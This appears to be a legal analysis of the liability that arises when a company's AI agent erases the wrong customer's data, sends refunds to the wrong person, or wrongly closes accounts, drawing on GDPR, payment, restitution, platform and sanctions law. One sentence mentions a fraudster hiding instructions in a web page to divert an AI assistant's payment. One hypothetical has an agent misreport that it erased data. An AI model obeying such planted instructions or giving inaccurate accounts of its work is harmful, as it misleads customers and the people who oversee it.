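| Processor | Only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or departed from the controller's lawful instructions |
| Software supplier that handles none of her data | Not under Article 82 |

Processors' duties include security under Article 32. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the vendor to the retailer's documented instructions, and keeps the vendor liable to the retailer for any sub-processor's failures. If the retailer and the vendor are both responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) lets the customer recover the whole amount from either. Under Article 82(5), the one that paid can then recover the part that corresponds to the other's responsibility.

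### When a regulator can impose a fine

A fine always requires intent or negligence. In the leading case, the Berlin regulator fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data in an archive that had no function for deleting them. German law required proof that an identified manager was at fault, but the CJEU removed that requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Pingen (2024), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, explains that a company can be at fault through anyone who acts on its behalf.

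The law firm Heuking (2023) noted that the court did not explain how to establish a company's intent or negligence independently of what any individual did. This gap matters for AI agents because software cannot be negligent, and the employee who approved the Bristol erasure probably wasn't either. A regulator would have to find the negligence in the company's arrangements, as the ICO did with Birthlink. Letting an agent erase records after a search by name alone would probably count as negligent. If the retailer's arrangements were sound and the agent made a freak error, *Deutsche Wohnen* suggests that the regulator could not fine the retailer, although the retailer might still owe compensation.

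Using a vendor's agent gives the controller little protection. In the Lithuanian case, *Case C-683/21, Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, acted incompatibly with the arrangements the controller had made, or acted in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. As Mondaq's *GDPR and administrative fines* explains, a processor that departs from its instructions in this way is itself liable as a controller.

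A vendor that used customers' data to train its own model without permission would fall within the first exception. The third is better read as covering a processor that does a different job from the one agreed, rather than one that does the agreed job badly, because an exception that covered every mistake would leave very little of the rule. The retailer could argue that the third applies because it never consented to erasing the Bristol customer's records, but it did consent to the vendor's agent searching for customers by name and erasing the records it found.

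The maximum fine is the same for breaching the basic principles as for ignoring a valid erasure request. In the EU, it is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law therefore treats neither erasing too much nor erasing too little as the less serious kind of infringement.

### How controllers handle erasure now

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities studied how controllers handle erasure requests. They contacted 7,943 organisations with a common questionnaire, and 764 responded: 431 from the public sector, 325 from the private sector and 8 others. Nine authorities used the questionnaire in formal investigations, and the rest used it mainly to gather facts.

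The sample does not represent European organisations in general. Each authority chose whom to contact, and some changed the questions. Answering was often voluntary, and in four countries with large mailings the response rate was between 0.6% and 14%. Organisations that neglect erasure requests were probably less likely to answer, so actual compliance may be worse than the "average" level that almost two thirds of the authorities reported.

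The EDPB identified seven recurring problems, most of which would also affect an AI agent.

| Problem | Likely effect on an AI agent |
|---|---|
| No complete, up-to-date procedure | The company has no clear rules to give the agent |
| Poor staff training | Reviewers don't recognise the agent's mistakes |
| Too little information for the public | Customers send vague requests |
| Misuse of exceptions | The agent refuses whole categories of request automatically |
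| Unclear retention periods | The agent can't tell whether the company still needs the data |
| Inconsistent deletion from backups | The agent confirms an erasure while copies remain |
| Weak anonymisation | The agent masks a name but leaves the person identifiable |

Seventeen authorities reported the first problem, and half of the authorities that responded were concerned about backups. Some controllers also confused closing an account with erasing data. They let customers delete their profiles but kept the information in internal systems. The Leeds customer asked for both, so an agent built on the same misunderstanding would close her account and wrongly report that it had erased all her data.

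Most of the organisations had received no erasure request in the last two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. A company with so few requests gains little from automating them and has almost no past cases to test an agent on. A large retailer receives many more requests, but it also has far more customers who share a name.

None of the seven problems is erasing the wrong person's data. This may mean that it seldom happens, or that people seldom notice. Wrongful erasure is harder to notice than an ignored request, because the person may not find out until she needs the records. The fines the EDPB describes were also for failures to act. Finland's authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined another company €6,000 for ignoring requests.

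### The retailer's position

The retailer's 72 hours to report the breach probably begin when the Bristol customer complains and an employee confirms that her records are gone. She has lost two proofs of purchase and access to her shop, so the retailer can hardly call a risk to her unlikely and should report the breach. It should also ask the delivery company and the payment provider to keep their copies of her data, and search the agent's logs for other customers with shared names, because the agent has probably made this mistake before.

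She can claim her lost profits and any proven distress. The retailer may argue that the account's closure, not the erasure, stopped her sales, but erasing the data that made up the account would have shut her shop anyway. The warranties are harder to value, because she has lost money on them only if a product fails and its manufacturer rejects her claim for lack of a receipt. If the search by name did not meet Article 32, she can also claim against the vendor, though she can't recover the same loss twice.

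The Leeds customer has a good complaint but a weak claim for damages. The retailer needs her payment details to send her refund, but if it discovers the mixup quickly, it may still be able to send the refund and then erase her data within the month. If it misses the deadline, it infringes Articles 12 and 17, but she will get compensation only if she can show that the delay harmed her.

The ICO could fine the retailer, but a fine over one customer's records seems unlikely unless the logs show that many other customers' records were also wrongly erased. Birthlink's fine worked out to £3.75 for each file it destroyed.

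## Wrong refunds and wrong account closures

The GDPR covers the Bristol customer's lost records, but it has little bearing on the money that went to the wrong card and doesn't settle whether the retailer was entitled to close her lamp shop. Refunds come under consumer law, payment law and the common-law rules on mistaken payments. Closures come mainly under the user's contract and, in the EU, a newer law on online platforms.

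### When the law requires a refund

Suppose Anna Clarke of Leeds asks for a refund on a faulty £80 coat, and the retailer's AI agent approves it but pays a different Anna Clarke. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a buyer can generally reject faulty goods within 30 days, and the seller must refund her within 14 days of agreeing that she is entitled to the money. If the agent writes that it has approved her refund, the retailer has agreed, and the 14 days start even if no employee notices. Air Canada similarly had to answer for its chatbot in *Moffatt*. The retailer's system shows a completed refund, but the retailer still has to pay the right customer before the 14 days end.

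Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU*, 2011), a buyer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing of her decision. It may withhold the refund until the goods arrive or she proves that she has sent them, so an AI agent may have to judge whether a photograph of a postal receipt is enough proof.

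Banks have much less time. If someone takes money from a customer's account without her consent, her bank must refund it by the end of the next business day under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. In Britain, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* set nearly the same deadline.

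In the United States, Regulation E gives a bank ten business days to investigate when a customer reports an error in an electronic transfer. The bank can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days.

| Situation | Deadline for the refund | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer withdraws from an online purchase | 14 days, though the seller may wait for the goods or proof of posting | National fines. Where several countries' authorities act together, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in those countries |
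| UK seller accepts that goods were faulty | 14 days | The CMA can fine the seller up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU or UK bank learns of an unauthorised payment | End of the next business day | Penalties differ by country |
| US bank learns of a possible error | 10 business days, or usually 45 with a provisional credit | The customer's losses, plus $100 to $1,000 in an individual lawsuit |

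The provisional credit resembles restriction of data under the GDPR. The customer has her money while the bank checks, and the bank can take the money back if it finds no error. The bank can do this because it controls the account it pays into, unlike a retailer that refunds a card.

The EU has agreed on a regulation to replace much of PSD2. According to the law firm Freshfields, it keeps the refund duty but lets a bank defer payment for up to 15 business days in some difficult cases. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

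The new regulation may also affect customers who let an AI assistant pay for them. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it. This arguably covers a fraudster who diverts the assistant's payment by hiding instructions in a web page. A customer whose assistant merely misunderstood her would have a weaker claim against her bank.

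PSD2 already has a rule for apps that instruct a customer's bank to make payments on her behalf. If such a payment turns out to be unauthorised, the European Banking Authority's *Article 73* sets out that the bank must still refund her first, and the app's operator must then immediately compensate the bank if the operator was liable. The operator must also prove that its own part of the process worked properly. An AI assistant's operator would come under this rule if it offered the same regulated service.

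None of this helps the retailer recover the £80 from its own bank. The retailer gave its agent permission to issue refunds, so the payment was authorised. Under PSD2, a transfer also counts as correctly executed if it goes to the account number the payer supplied, even if that account belongs to the wrong person. The banks must make reasonable efforts to help recover the money, but they don't have to replace it.

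### Getting a mistaken refund back

English law generally lets someone who pays by mistake recover the money from the recipient, even if the payer was careless. In the leading case, *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an insurer paid a widow on her husband's policy after forgetting that it had lapsed.

An AI agent has no beliefs in the legal sense, so it cannot hold a false one as the insurer's directors did. In the Anna Clarke case, the retailer can rely on the mistake of the employee who approved the payment, because she thought she was paying the woman who had returned the coat. If nobody had reviewed the payment, the retailer would have to point to another mistake. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), a case about trusts, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a false assumption can be a mistake even if the person never consciously thought about it. A retailer that assumed its software was paying the right people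 would therefore probably succeed, but the law is not settled for language models.

In August 2020 the American bank Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them nearly $900 million, mostly its own money. Three people had approved the payment in software with a confusing screen. Some lenders returned the money, but others held on to about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it because Revlon owed them that amount. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2022, partly because the loan was not yet due.

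The recipient's main defence in England is change of position, which the House of Lords recognised in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). Someone who received the money in good faith and spent it in a way she otherwise wouldn't have need not repay what she spent. If the Bristol customer believed the £80 was a genuine refund and spent £50 of it on a dinner she would not otherwise have bought, she owes £30. If she spent the money on her usual groceries, she owes all £80, because she saved the same amount of her own money.

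She loses the defence if she knew or suspected that the money wasn't hers. A customer who had returned nothing probably would, but someone with several returns in progress could easily miss the error. The retailer can still claim the money back if it was careless, and her own carelessness does not by itself defeat her defence. In *Dextra Bank v Bank of Jamaica* (2001), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, declined to weigh the two sides' fault against each other. American law has a similar defence.

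The retailer will probably never use these rules to recover £80, because a claim would cost more than that. It also can't simply charge her card again, because she did not agree to that payment and her bank would have to refund it by the next business day. The retailer holds the proceeds of her lamp sales and might deduct the £80 from them if her marketplace contract allows it. That would be unwise, though, when it has just closed her shop by mistake.

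A retailer can reasonably write off mistakes like this. If its agent sent 100 refunds of £80 to the wrong people in a year, recovering the £8,000 might cost more than the retailer would get back. But if the customers who were owed those refunds are still waiting for them, the retailer still has to pay them.

A retailer that sends an £80 refund to a customer in Bristol instead of the customer in Leeds who was due it still owes the Leeds customer £80. It recovers the mistaken payment only if the Bristol customer returns the money. Meanwhile, the Leeds customer has to wait for her refund. She can complain to her card provider, which may reverse the original purchase (a chargeback). If the retailer's agent doesn't check for chargebacks before correcting its mistake, she may get her money back twice.

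### Closures that the law requires

A wrong refund usually harms the company that made it, while a wrong account closure mostly harms the user. Until recently, most closures were the company's own choice, but two laws now require platforms to deny people access.

The first is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022. Article 23 requires online platforms, including marketplaces, to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", meaning content whose illegality is obvious to a layperson without detailed analysis. Small companies are mostly exempt. The platform must warn the user first and suspend her only for a reasonable period. It must also consider how much illegal content she posted, what share of her posts it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what she intended.

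Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to temporarily suspend a marketplace seller who keeps offering obvious counterfeits after a warning. It probably does not require this for a seller with three doubtful listings out of 4,000, and an AI agent that counts only the three complaints will suspend her wrongly. To close an account permanently, a platform needs another justification, usually in its terms of service. A platform that breaks the DSA, including by failing to suspend, can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

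Australia's rule affects many more accounts. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having social media accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, focused first on ten platforms. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that these platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. The total was 5 million by July, according to the Associated Press's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). One child may have several of these accounts.

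Meta (2026) removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts between December and June. Reuters' *Meta says it has taken down 756,000 Australian teen accounts* reports 462,000 removals on Instagram and 294,000 on Facebook. Meta uses AI to look for clues to a user's age, such as birthday posts and mentions of school grades, and to help review reports that a user is under age. It says this is more accurate than human review alone but gives no figure for accounts removed by mistake. Systems like these mostly classify users and may not be AI agents, but users who lose their accounts have the same problem either way.

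Closing a 17-year-old's account is a wrongful execution, and leaving a 14-year-old's open is a wrongful omission if the platform should have caught it. eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost accounts, but did not think the problem was widespread on any platform. That offers little reassurance about individual errors, because if 1% of the 5 million closed accounts belonged to people old enough to keep them, platforms wrongly closed 50,000.

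The evidence that platforms failed to close accounts is much stronger. eSafety reported that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1% by March, based on an evaluation that follows more than 4,000 children and families. In an earlier survey of 898 parents, about seven in ten of those whose children had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said the child still had the account. The most common reason was that the platform had never asked the child to prove their age.

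Some platforms, trying to avoid wrongful closures, failed to close accounts they should have closed. At least one invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered it incorrectly. Many platforms estimate age from a photograph of the face, which is less accurate near the age limit. Some also allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, in five attempts and 89% in ten. Repeated photographs of the same face are not independent, so the real figures would differ, but extra attempts can't lower the child's chance of passing.

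The fines for failing to keep children out should push platforms the other way, but that incentive may be weak. A court can fine a platform only if it did not take reasonable steps overall, so missing one child costs it almost nothing. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million. If a platform missed a million children, one maximum fine would come to A$49.50 per account, which may be less than a young user is worth to it over several years.

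The government wants to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. On 1 July 2026, the lower house passed a bill to strengthen enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*.

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, have challenged the ban in Australia's High Court. The court heard the case in November 2026 and will probably take months to decide. If they win, many former users may want their accounts back, and whether a platform can restore them will depend on what it kept.

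### What a European user can demand

The DSA gives users several protections against wrongful suspension. Under Article 17, a platform must give the user clear and specific reasons by the time the suspension starts. The reasons must include the facts, the rule it says she broke, and whether it used automated means.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform may not decide it "solely on the basis of automated means". An AI agent can therefore suspend her, but a person must be involved in any decision to reject her complaint. It is less clear how much that person must do. An employee who sees only the agent's summary may repeat its mistake, as the retailer's employee did.

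If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent body under Article 21 of the DSA. Appeals Centre Europe's *German Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that takes disputes over accounts on platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Such bodies cost the user little or nothing, but their decisions don't bind the platform. She would have to go to court to recover lost income, and Article 54 lets her claim compensation there for harm caused by a breach of the DSA. If the platform suspended her by mistake but followed the correct procedure, it may not have breached the DSA, and she would then need a claim in contract.

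These rights don't always work in practice. NL Times' *Dutch organizations demand Meta stop blocking LGBTQIA+ accounts* (2026) reports that the campaign group Bits of Freedom accuses Meta of blocking LGBTQIA+ accounts without good reason or a chance to appeal. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, found "systematic unfairness" in how Meta disables accounts. The board found this even though it thought the closure in that case was fully justified.

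Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies beyond online platforms, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with them makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it and protects their interests. Where the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the result. Ending a seller's contract has a legal effect, but closing an account that someone uses only for browsing probably doesn't affect them enough for the right to apply.

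Companies often try to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. The CJEU limited this approach in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did, would not count as having made a decision.

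The retailer's employee also drew strongly on the agent's output, since she saw little else. An EU court could follow *SCHUFA* and treat the agent's choice of customer as the decision. The company might reply that *SCHUFA* concerned two separate businesses, whereas here one business chose the customer and approved the result. But if the employee can't detect an error when she approves the result, her approval does little to make the decision a human one, whichever company employs her.

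Britain has since replaced Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which probably describes the closure in Bristol. These safeguards would help her reopen the shop but would not have prevented the agent from closing it.

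### What courts have ordered

The best-known European case on an automated restriction involves Danny Mekić, a Dutch user whose account X limited because of a post from October 2023. X told him in November that systems looking for child sexual exploitation had triggered the restriction. It did not identify the post until January 2024, by which time it had concluded that the post broke no rule. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had failed to give him proper reasons. The court also ordered X to answer his GDPR requests for information or pay a penalty of €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty was for disobeying the order and was not based on his loss.

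German courts have gone further and ordered accounts reopened. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) ordered a social network in March 2026 to restore an account it had closed in September 2022. The court treated the permanent closure as a termination of the user's contract, which the network had to justify. The network couldn't, because it had since deleted the post that prompted the closure.

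The user received no damages and had to pay 64% of the legal costs, because much of the rest of his claim failed. The court also refused to order the network to restore his links to other accounts, because he hadn't specified them. A user who can no longer log in may struggle to list hundreds of connections, although the court suggested that this claimant could first have demanded the information from the network.

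This case is relevant to any company that erases data when it closes an account. If the retailer's agent deletes the messages that led it to close an account, the retailer loses the evidence it would need to defend the closure.

In July 2026 Frankfurt's higher regional court dealt with a closure much faster. In April, Meta had deactivated the Instagram account of an influencer with almost a million followers, citing unspecified violations of its standards. In June it restored the account and blocked it again within seconds, this time citing intellectual property. LHR's *OLG Frankfurt* infers that uncontrolled automation was at work, but LHR is the law firm that represented the influencer. The court based its decision on Meta's missing and changing reasons. It prohibited Meta from keeping the account deactivated and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for violations. It considered the matter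 urgent because she might lose followers permanently, even if she later won at trial.

The Frankfurt court used competition law, which prohibits powerful companies from treating dependent businesses arbitrarily. According to LHR's *Instagram account blocked*, a Berlin court had similarly held in 2025 that deactivating an account without first hearing the user can be an abuse of market dominance, except in urgent cases. These arguments are available mainly against large platforms, because a retailer with a modest marketplace may not have enough power over its sellers.

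Neither the Munich nor the Frankfurt ruling set an amount for lost business. The largest known payments over suspended accounts are American settlements with Donald Trump, whom several platforms suspended in January 2021. Meta agreed to pay $25 million and YouTube $24.5 million. But those suspensions were deliberate decisions about a president, so the sums are almost no help in estimating what a shopkeeper would receive after a software error.

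### The weaker position of American users

Ordinary American users nearly always lose lawsuits over account closures. In *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*, Goldman describes two rulings that a federal trial court in California issued on 28 April 2026 and counts dozens of earlier failed suits. In the first case, the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate sued over six Instagram accounts and alleged $50 million in losses. In the second, a state senate candidate named Ligon sued over suspended Facebook accounts and campaign advertisements.

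Meta's main defence was section 230, a 1996 federal statute that prevents claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courts regard removing an account as a publishing decision, so the statute generally bars such claims. Section 230 also has a separate immunity for good-faith removal. Ligon argued that Meta's algorithm had driven the decision. The judge replied that using an algorithm to help with publishing decisions does not remove the protection, which suggests that the protection would still apply if an AI agent closed the account.

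The two rulings differ on whether section 230 bars claims based on a promise of notice and appeal. In the Tates' case, the court applied section 230 to the claim that Meta had promised notice and an appeal. In Ligon's case, the court held that sending notices and hearing appeals are not publishing, so section 230 did not bar that part of the claim. Goldman prefers the Tate ruling, because a platform needs to give notice or hear an appeal only when it decides not to publish something. The Ligon ruling seems better for a specific written promise, since a platform can explain why it closed an account and still keep it closed.

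The disagreement did not affect either result. The Tates' lawyer could not find such a promise in Meta's terms during an hour-long hearing, and Ligon's remaining claims failed on their merits. Companies can leave such promises out of their terms of service, but in the EU, a company covered by the DSA can't remove the duty to give reasons by changing its terms.

American law therefore protects customers very differently in the two cases. A customer whose bank ignores an unauthorised transfer can rely on a deadline and a minimum sum, but one whose platform account disappears may have neither, even if the account earned her much more than the disputed payment.

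### Which error comes to light, and what can be undone

| Error | Who is likely to notice | How soon | What the company can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong person | The recipient, or the company's accounts team | Perhaps never | The money, unless the recipient honestly spent it |
| Refund not paid | The customer who is owed it | Usually within weeks | The full amount, but not the delay |
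| Account wrongly closed | The user | At the next login | Access, and any data it kept, but not lost sales or followers |
| Account wrongly left open | A parent, a regulator or nobody | Often months later | Nothing, though it can still close the account |

A company is more likely to notice a wrong refund than a wrong account closure. Its finance team can match refunds to returned goods and find any that were paid without a return. It has no similar check for closures, because an account closed by mistake looks the same in the database as one its owner asked to close. The retailer therefore depends on the Bristol customer to complain, and she may not be able to log in to the page where sellers make complaints.

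Besides her GDPR claim, the Bristol customer can sue for the two lost weeks under her marketplace contract. The agent also gave her no reasons or notice, although a 2019 EU regulation that Britain kept generally requires a marketplace to give business sellers reasons and 30 days' notice before ending its service to them.

The retailer's terms may cap what it owes her or exclude lost profits. She is a trader when she sells lamps, so she doesn't have the stronger protection consumers have against unfair terms. But if the retailer wrote the terms, a court can refuse to apply a limit that is unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The retailer would have to show that a clause excluding all liability for closing the wrong person's shop is reasonable.

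## When the law required the act: statutory excuses and conflicting duties

A company sued over a refund, an erasure or an account closure may argue that the law required it. Sometimes this is a complete defence. If the Leeds customer asks for her data to be erased and later regrets losing her order history, she has no claim, because the retailer did what she was entitled to demand. But the retailer's duty to her doesn't excuse what the agent did to the Bristol customer, who is also called Anna Clarke and had made no request.

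The defence therefore depends on whether the duty applied. An AI agent can get this wrong by choosing the wrong person, misreading the rule, or applying the right rule to more data than it covers.

### A real duty and a mistaken one

A British sanctions case illustrates the difference. Irish companies had leased aircraft to two Russian airlines and held as security letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay on demand. When the airlines defaulted in March 2022, the lessors demanded about $69 million from the London branch of UniCredit, a German bank. Britain had just extended its sanctions on Russia to cover civilian aircraft, and the bank refused to pay until it had a licence. It later paid the principal, but interest and legal costs remained in dispute.

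In *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch (Respondent) v Celestial Aviation Services Ltd (Appellant)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that the sanctions prohibited payment, so the bank owed no interest for the period before it got its licences. The court also said that if the bank had been wrong about the sanctions, section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 would have protected it even from a claim for the debt itself. That section protects anyone who acts, or fails to act, "in the reasonable belief" that this complies with sanctions regulations. The remarks on section 44 were not necessary to the result, so they don't strictly bind other courts, but the judges made them because the point is likely to affect many other cases.

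A bank needs section 44 only if it is wrong about the sanctions, and it then has no other excuse. Most laws have no equivalent. A company that breaks a contract is generally liable even if its mistake was honest. The GDPR lets a controller process data when necessary to comply with a legal obligation "to which the controller is subject", which does not include an obligation it only thinks it has.

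It is also hard to predict which beliefs a court will find reasonable. In *UniCredit*, the trial judge found the bank's belief about a regulation unreasonable, but the Court of Appeal disagreed (Stephens, 2026). A company therefore can't be sure it will be protected when its agent misreads a regulation.

### Suspicion without a person

Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank commits an offence if it transfers money it suspects comes from crime, unless it first reports its suspicion and gets consent. It must hold the payment for up to seven working days while the authorities decide, and for another 31 days if they refuse. The customer may lose money in the meantime, and the bank often can't explain the delay.

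In 2006 and 2007 HSBC delayed several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, including one of about $28 million. Shah claimed that the delays and the bank's silence led the Zimbabwean authorities to seize his assets, costing him about $331 million. One of his arguments was that a suspicion generated by a computer program falls outside the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 because no human being holds it.

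In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, Lord Justice Longmore (2010) accepted that the position "may be less clear in theory" but thought it "almost impossible to suppose" that a bank could file a report without human input. According to HSBC's evidence, at least three employees had suspected each transaction. The Court of Appeal still sent the case to trial because the bank had to prove its suspicion.

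HSBC won the Shah case in 2012. Macfarlanes' *Suspicious minds* (2012) explains that the trial court implied a term into the customer's contract that lets a bank refuse a payment it suspects. CMS Law-Now's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* (2012) says that the employee who decided to report Shah had no formal responsibility for the HSBC company involved, but the court accepted him as its "de facto" reporting officer. The judge evidently wanted a person whose suspicion could count as the bank's.

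An AI agent could now review a payment, file the report and block the money without anyone at the bank reading the file, which could undermine the bank's defence. Under the Act, money is criminal property only if the alleged offender knows or suspects that it comes from crime. If nobody at the bank suspected anything, the bank could lawfully have paid and had no reason under the Act to refuse. The bank might reply that it suspects whatever its system flags, since it chose the system for that purpose, and *Shah* leaves that argument open.

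A bank can avoid the problem by having an employee read the alert. The employee need only think there is a "possibility, which is more than fanciful", and doesn't need reasonable grounds. If the Bristol customer's bank confused her with a suspected fraudster of the same name, and an employee honestly believed the alert, the bank would probably have a defence, even if the employee couldn't have spotted the error. A similarly uninformed approval gave the retailer no defence to her GDPR claim.

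Since 2015 the Act has also excluded civil liability for a report made in good faith. vLex's *Civil Liability Protection For Those Making Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs)* explains that the change protects those who delay a customer's transaction while waiting for consent. The test for sanctions is stricter because section 44 requires a reasonable belief, which courts assess objectively, according to Mondaq's *Navigating sanctions and payment commitments*. A bank would struggle to meet that test if its agent matched customers to the sanctions list by name alone when the list also gave dates of birth.

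American law gives banks immunity for reporting possible crimes to the government, but not for deciding to close a customer's account. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), while those in New York and Boston found no such condition in the statute. Under the New York and Boston rulings, it may therefore not matter whether a person or a program produced the suspicion.

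The American sanctions statute has its own protection from liability for anything done in good faith in reliance on it or its regulations, including freezing money. It does not specify whose good faith counts when software freezes the account.

### Removing material in good faith

Under American copyright law, a site that hosts files for its users is generally immune from damages for the users' infringements if it promptly removes a file after a valid complaint. Removal is a condition of immunity rather than a duty, since the site may refuse and defend itself in court.

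Section 512(g) of the statute, in the official text from GovInfo, protects a site from liability to a user whose material it removed in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. To keep this immunity after removing a user's file because of a complaint, the site must promptly tell her. If she formally objects, it must restore the file within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. A site whose agent has permanently deleted the only copy can't restore it, so the site may lose the immunity.

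The immunity also covers only material that someone has claimed is infringing or that appears to infringe. If a complaint named a listing by the Leeds customer and the agent removed one by the Bristol customer, the immunity probably would not protect the retailer, even if the mistake was honest.

The closest ruling on good faith in automated decisions concerns the people who send copyright complaints. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that a copyright owner must form a good-faith belief that a use is unlawful before complaining about it. The judges added that computer algorithms seemed an acceptable way to process large volumes of material, but removed that passage when they amended the opinion in 2016. They did not rule that algorithms are unacceptable, so the question remains open.

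Section 230(c)(2), the good-faith immunity for online services, fits legally required acts even less well. It protects action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service "considers" objectionable. A platform can hardly argue both that it closed an account voluntarily and that the law forced it to.

The word "considers" is less of an obstacle to automation. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois applied the immunity to Comcast, an internet provider whose filters had blocked a marketer's bulk emails. The court asked whether Comcast considered the emails objectionable, not whether they were. This suggests that a company can express its opinion through filters it has chosen. But the retailer had no objection to the Bristol customer's lamps, so it had no such opinion for its agent to act on.

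American platforms seldom need this immunity because section 230's broader protection for publishing decisions doesn't require good faith. That broader protection defeated most of the Tate brothers' claims.

### Erase or keep

A duty to erase data often meets a duty to keep some of it. British companies, for example, generally have to keep the records behind their tax returns for six years. The exceptions in Article 17(3) of the GDPR prevent most such conflicts, but only if the agent separates the data correctly. For the Leeds customer, that would mean something like this:

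| Data | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| Record of the coat's sale and refund | Keep for the tax period |
| Messages that led to the mix-up | Keep while the Bristol customer may sue |
| Browsing history and advertising profile | Erase |
| Saved payment details | Erase once the refund has gone through |

An agent that erases all four destroys records the law requires to be kept. Refusing the whole request because an exception covers part of it is also an error, since the rest must still be erased.

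Under anti-money-laundering rules, a British bank must keep records of its identity checks on a customer for five years after the relationship ends. It must then delete the personal data it collected for those checks, unless another law or legal proceedings require it to keep them, or the customer consents. If a customer left on 1 March 2026, her bank would generally break the rules if it either deleted the file in February 2031 or still held it that April. An agent that counted the five years from the day she opened the account would delete the file years too early.

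Most conflicts between a duty to erase data and a duty to retain it are only apparent, because the law that requires erasure makes an exception for data that another law requires to be retained. Conflicts between different countries' laws are harder to resolve.

### The order to keep deleted chats

When someone sues or is likely to, the other side must stop deleting possible evidence. Lawyers call the instruction to stop a litigation hold. OpenAI usually removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. The New York Times and other publishers, who sued OpenAI over copyright in New York, wanted it to keep these chats because they might show ChatGPT reproducing news articles.

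In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't say in its later answers that it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

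OpenAI objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order conflicted with its promises to users. The company wrote that it complied because "we must follow the law", and it stored the chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them. The order covered most consumer accounts and many business customers' API data, but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

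European users could have argued that OpenAI had no right to keep their chats. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so it excludes an order from a New York court. OpenAI might have relied instead on the exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that it was necessary to keep every deleted chat in case some were relevant.

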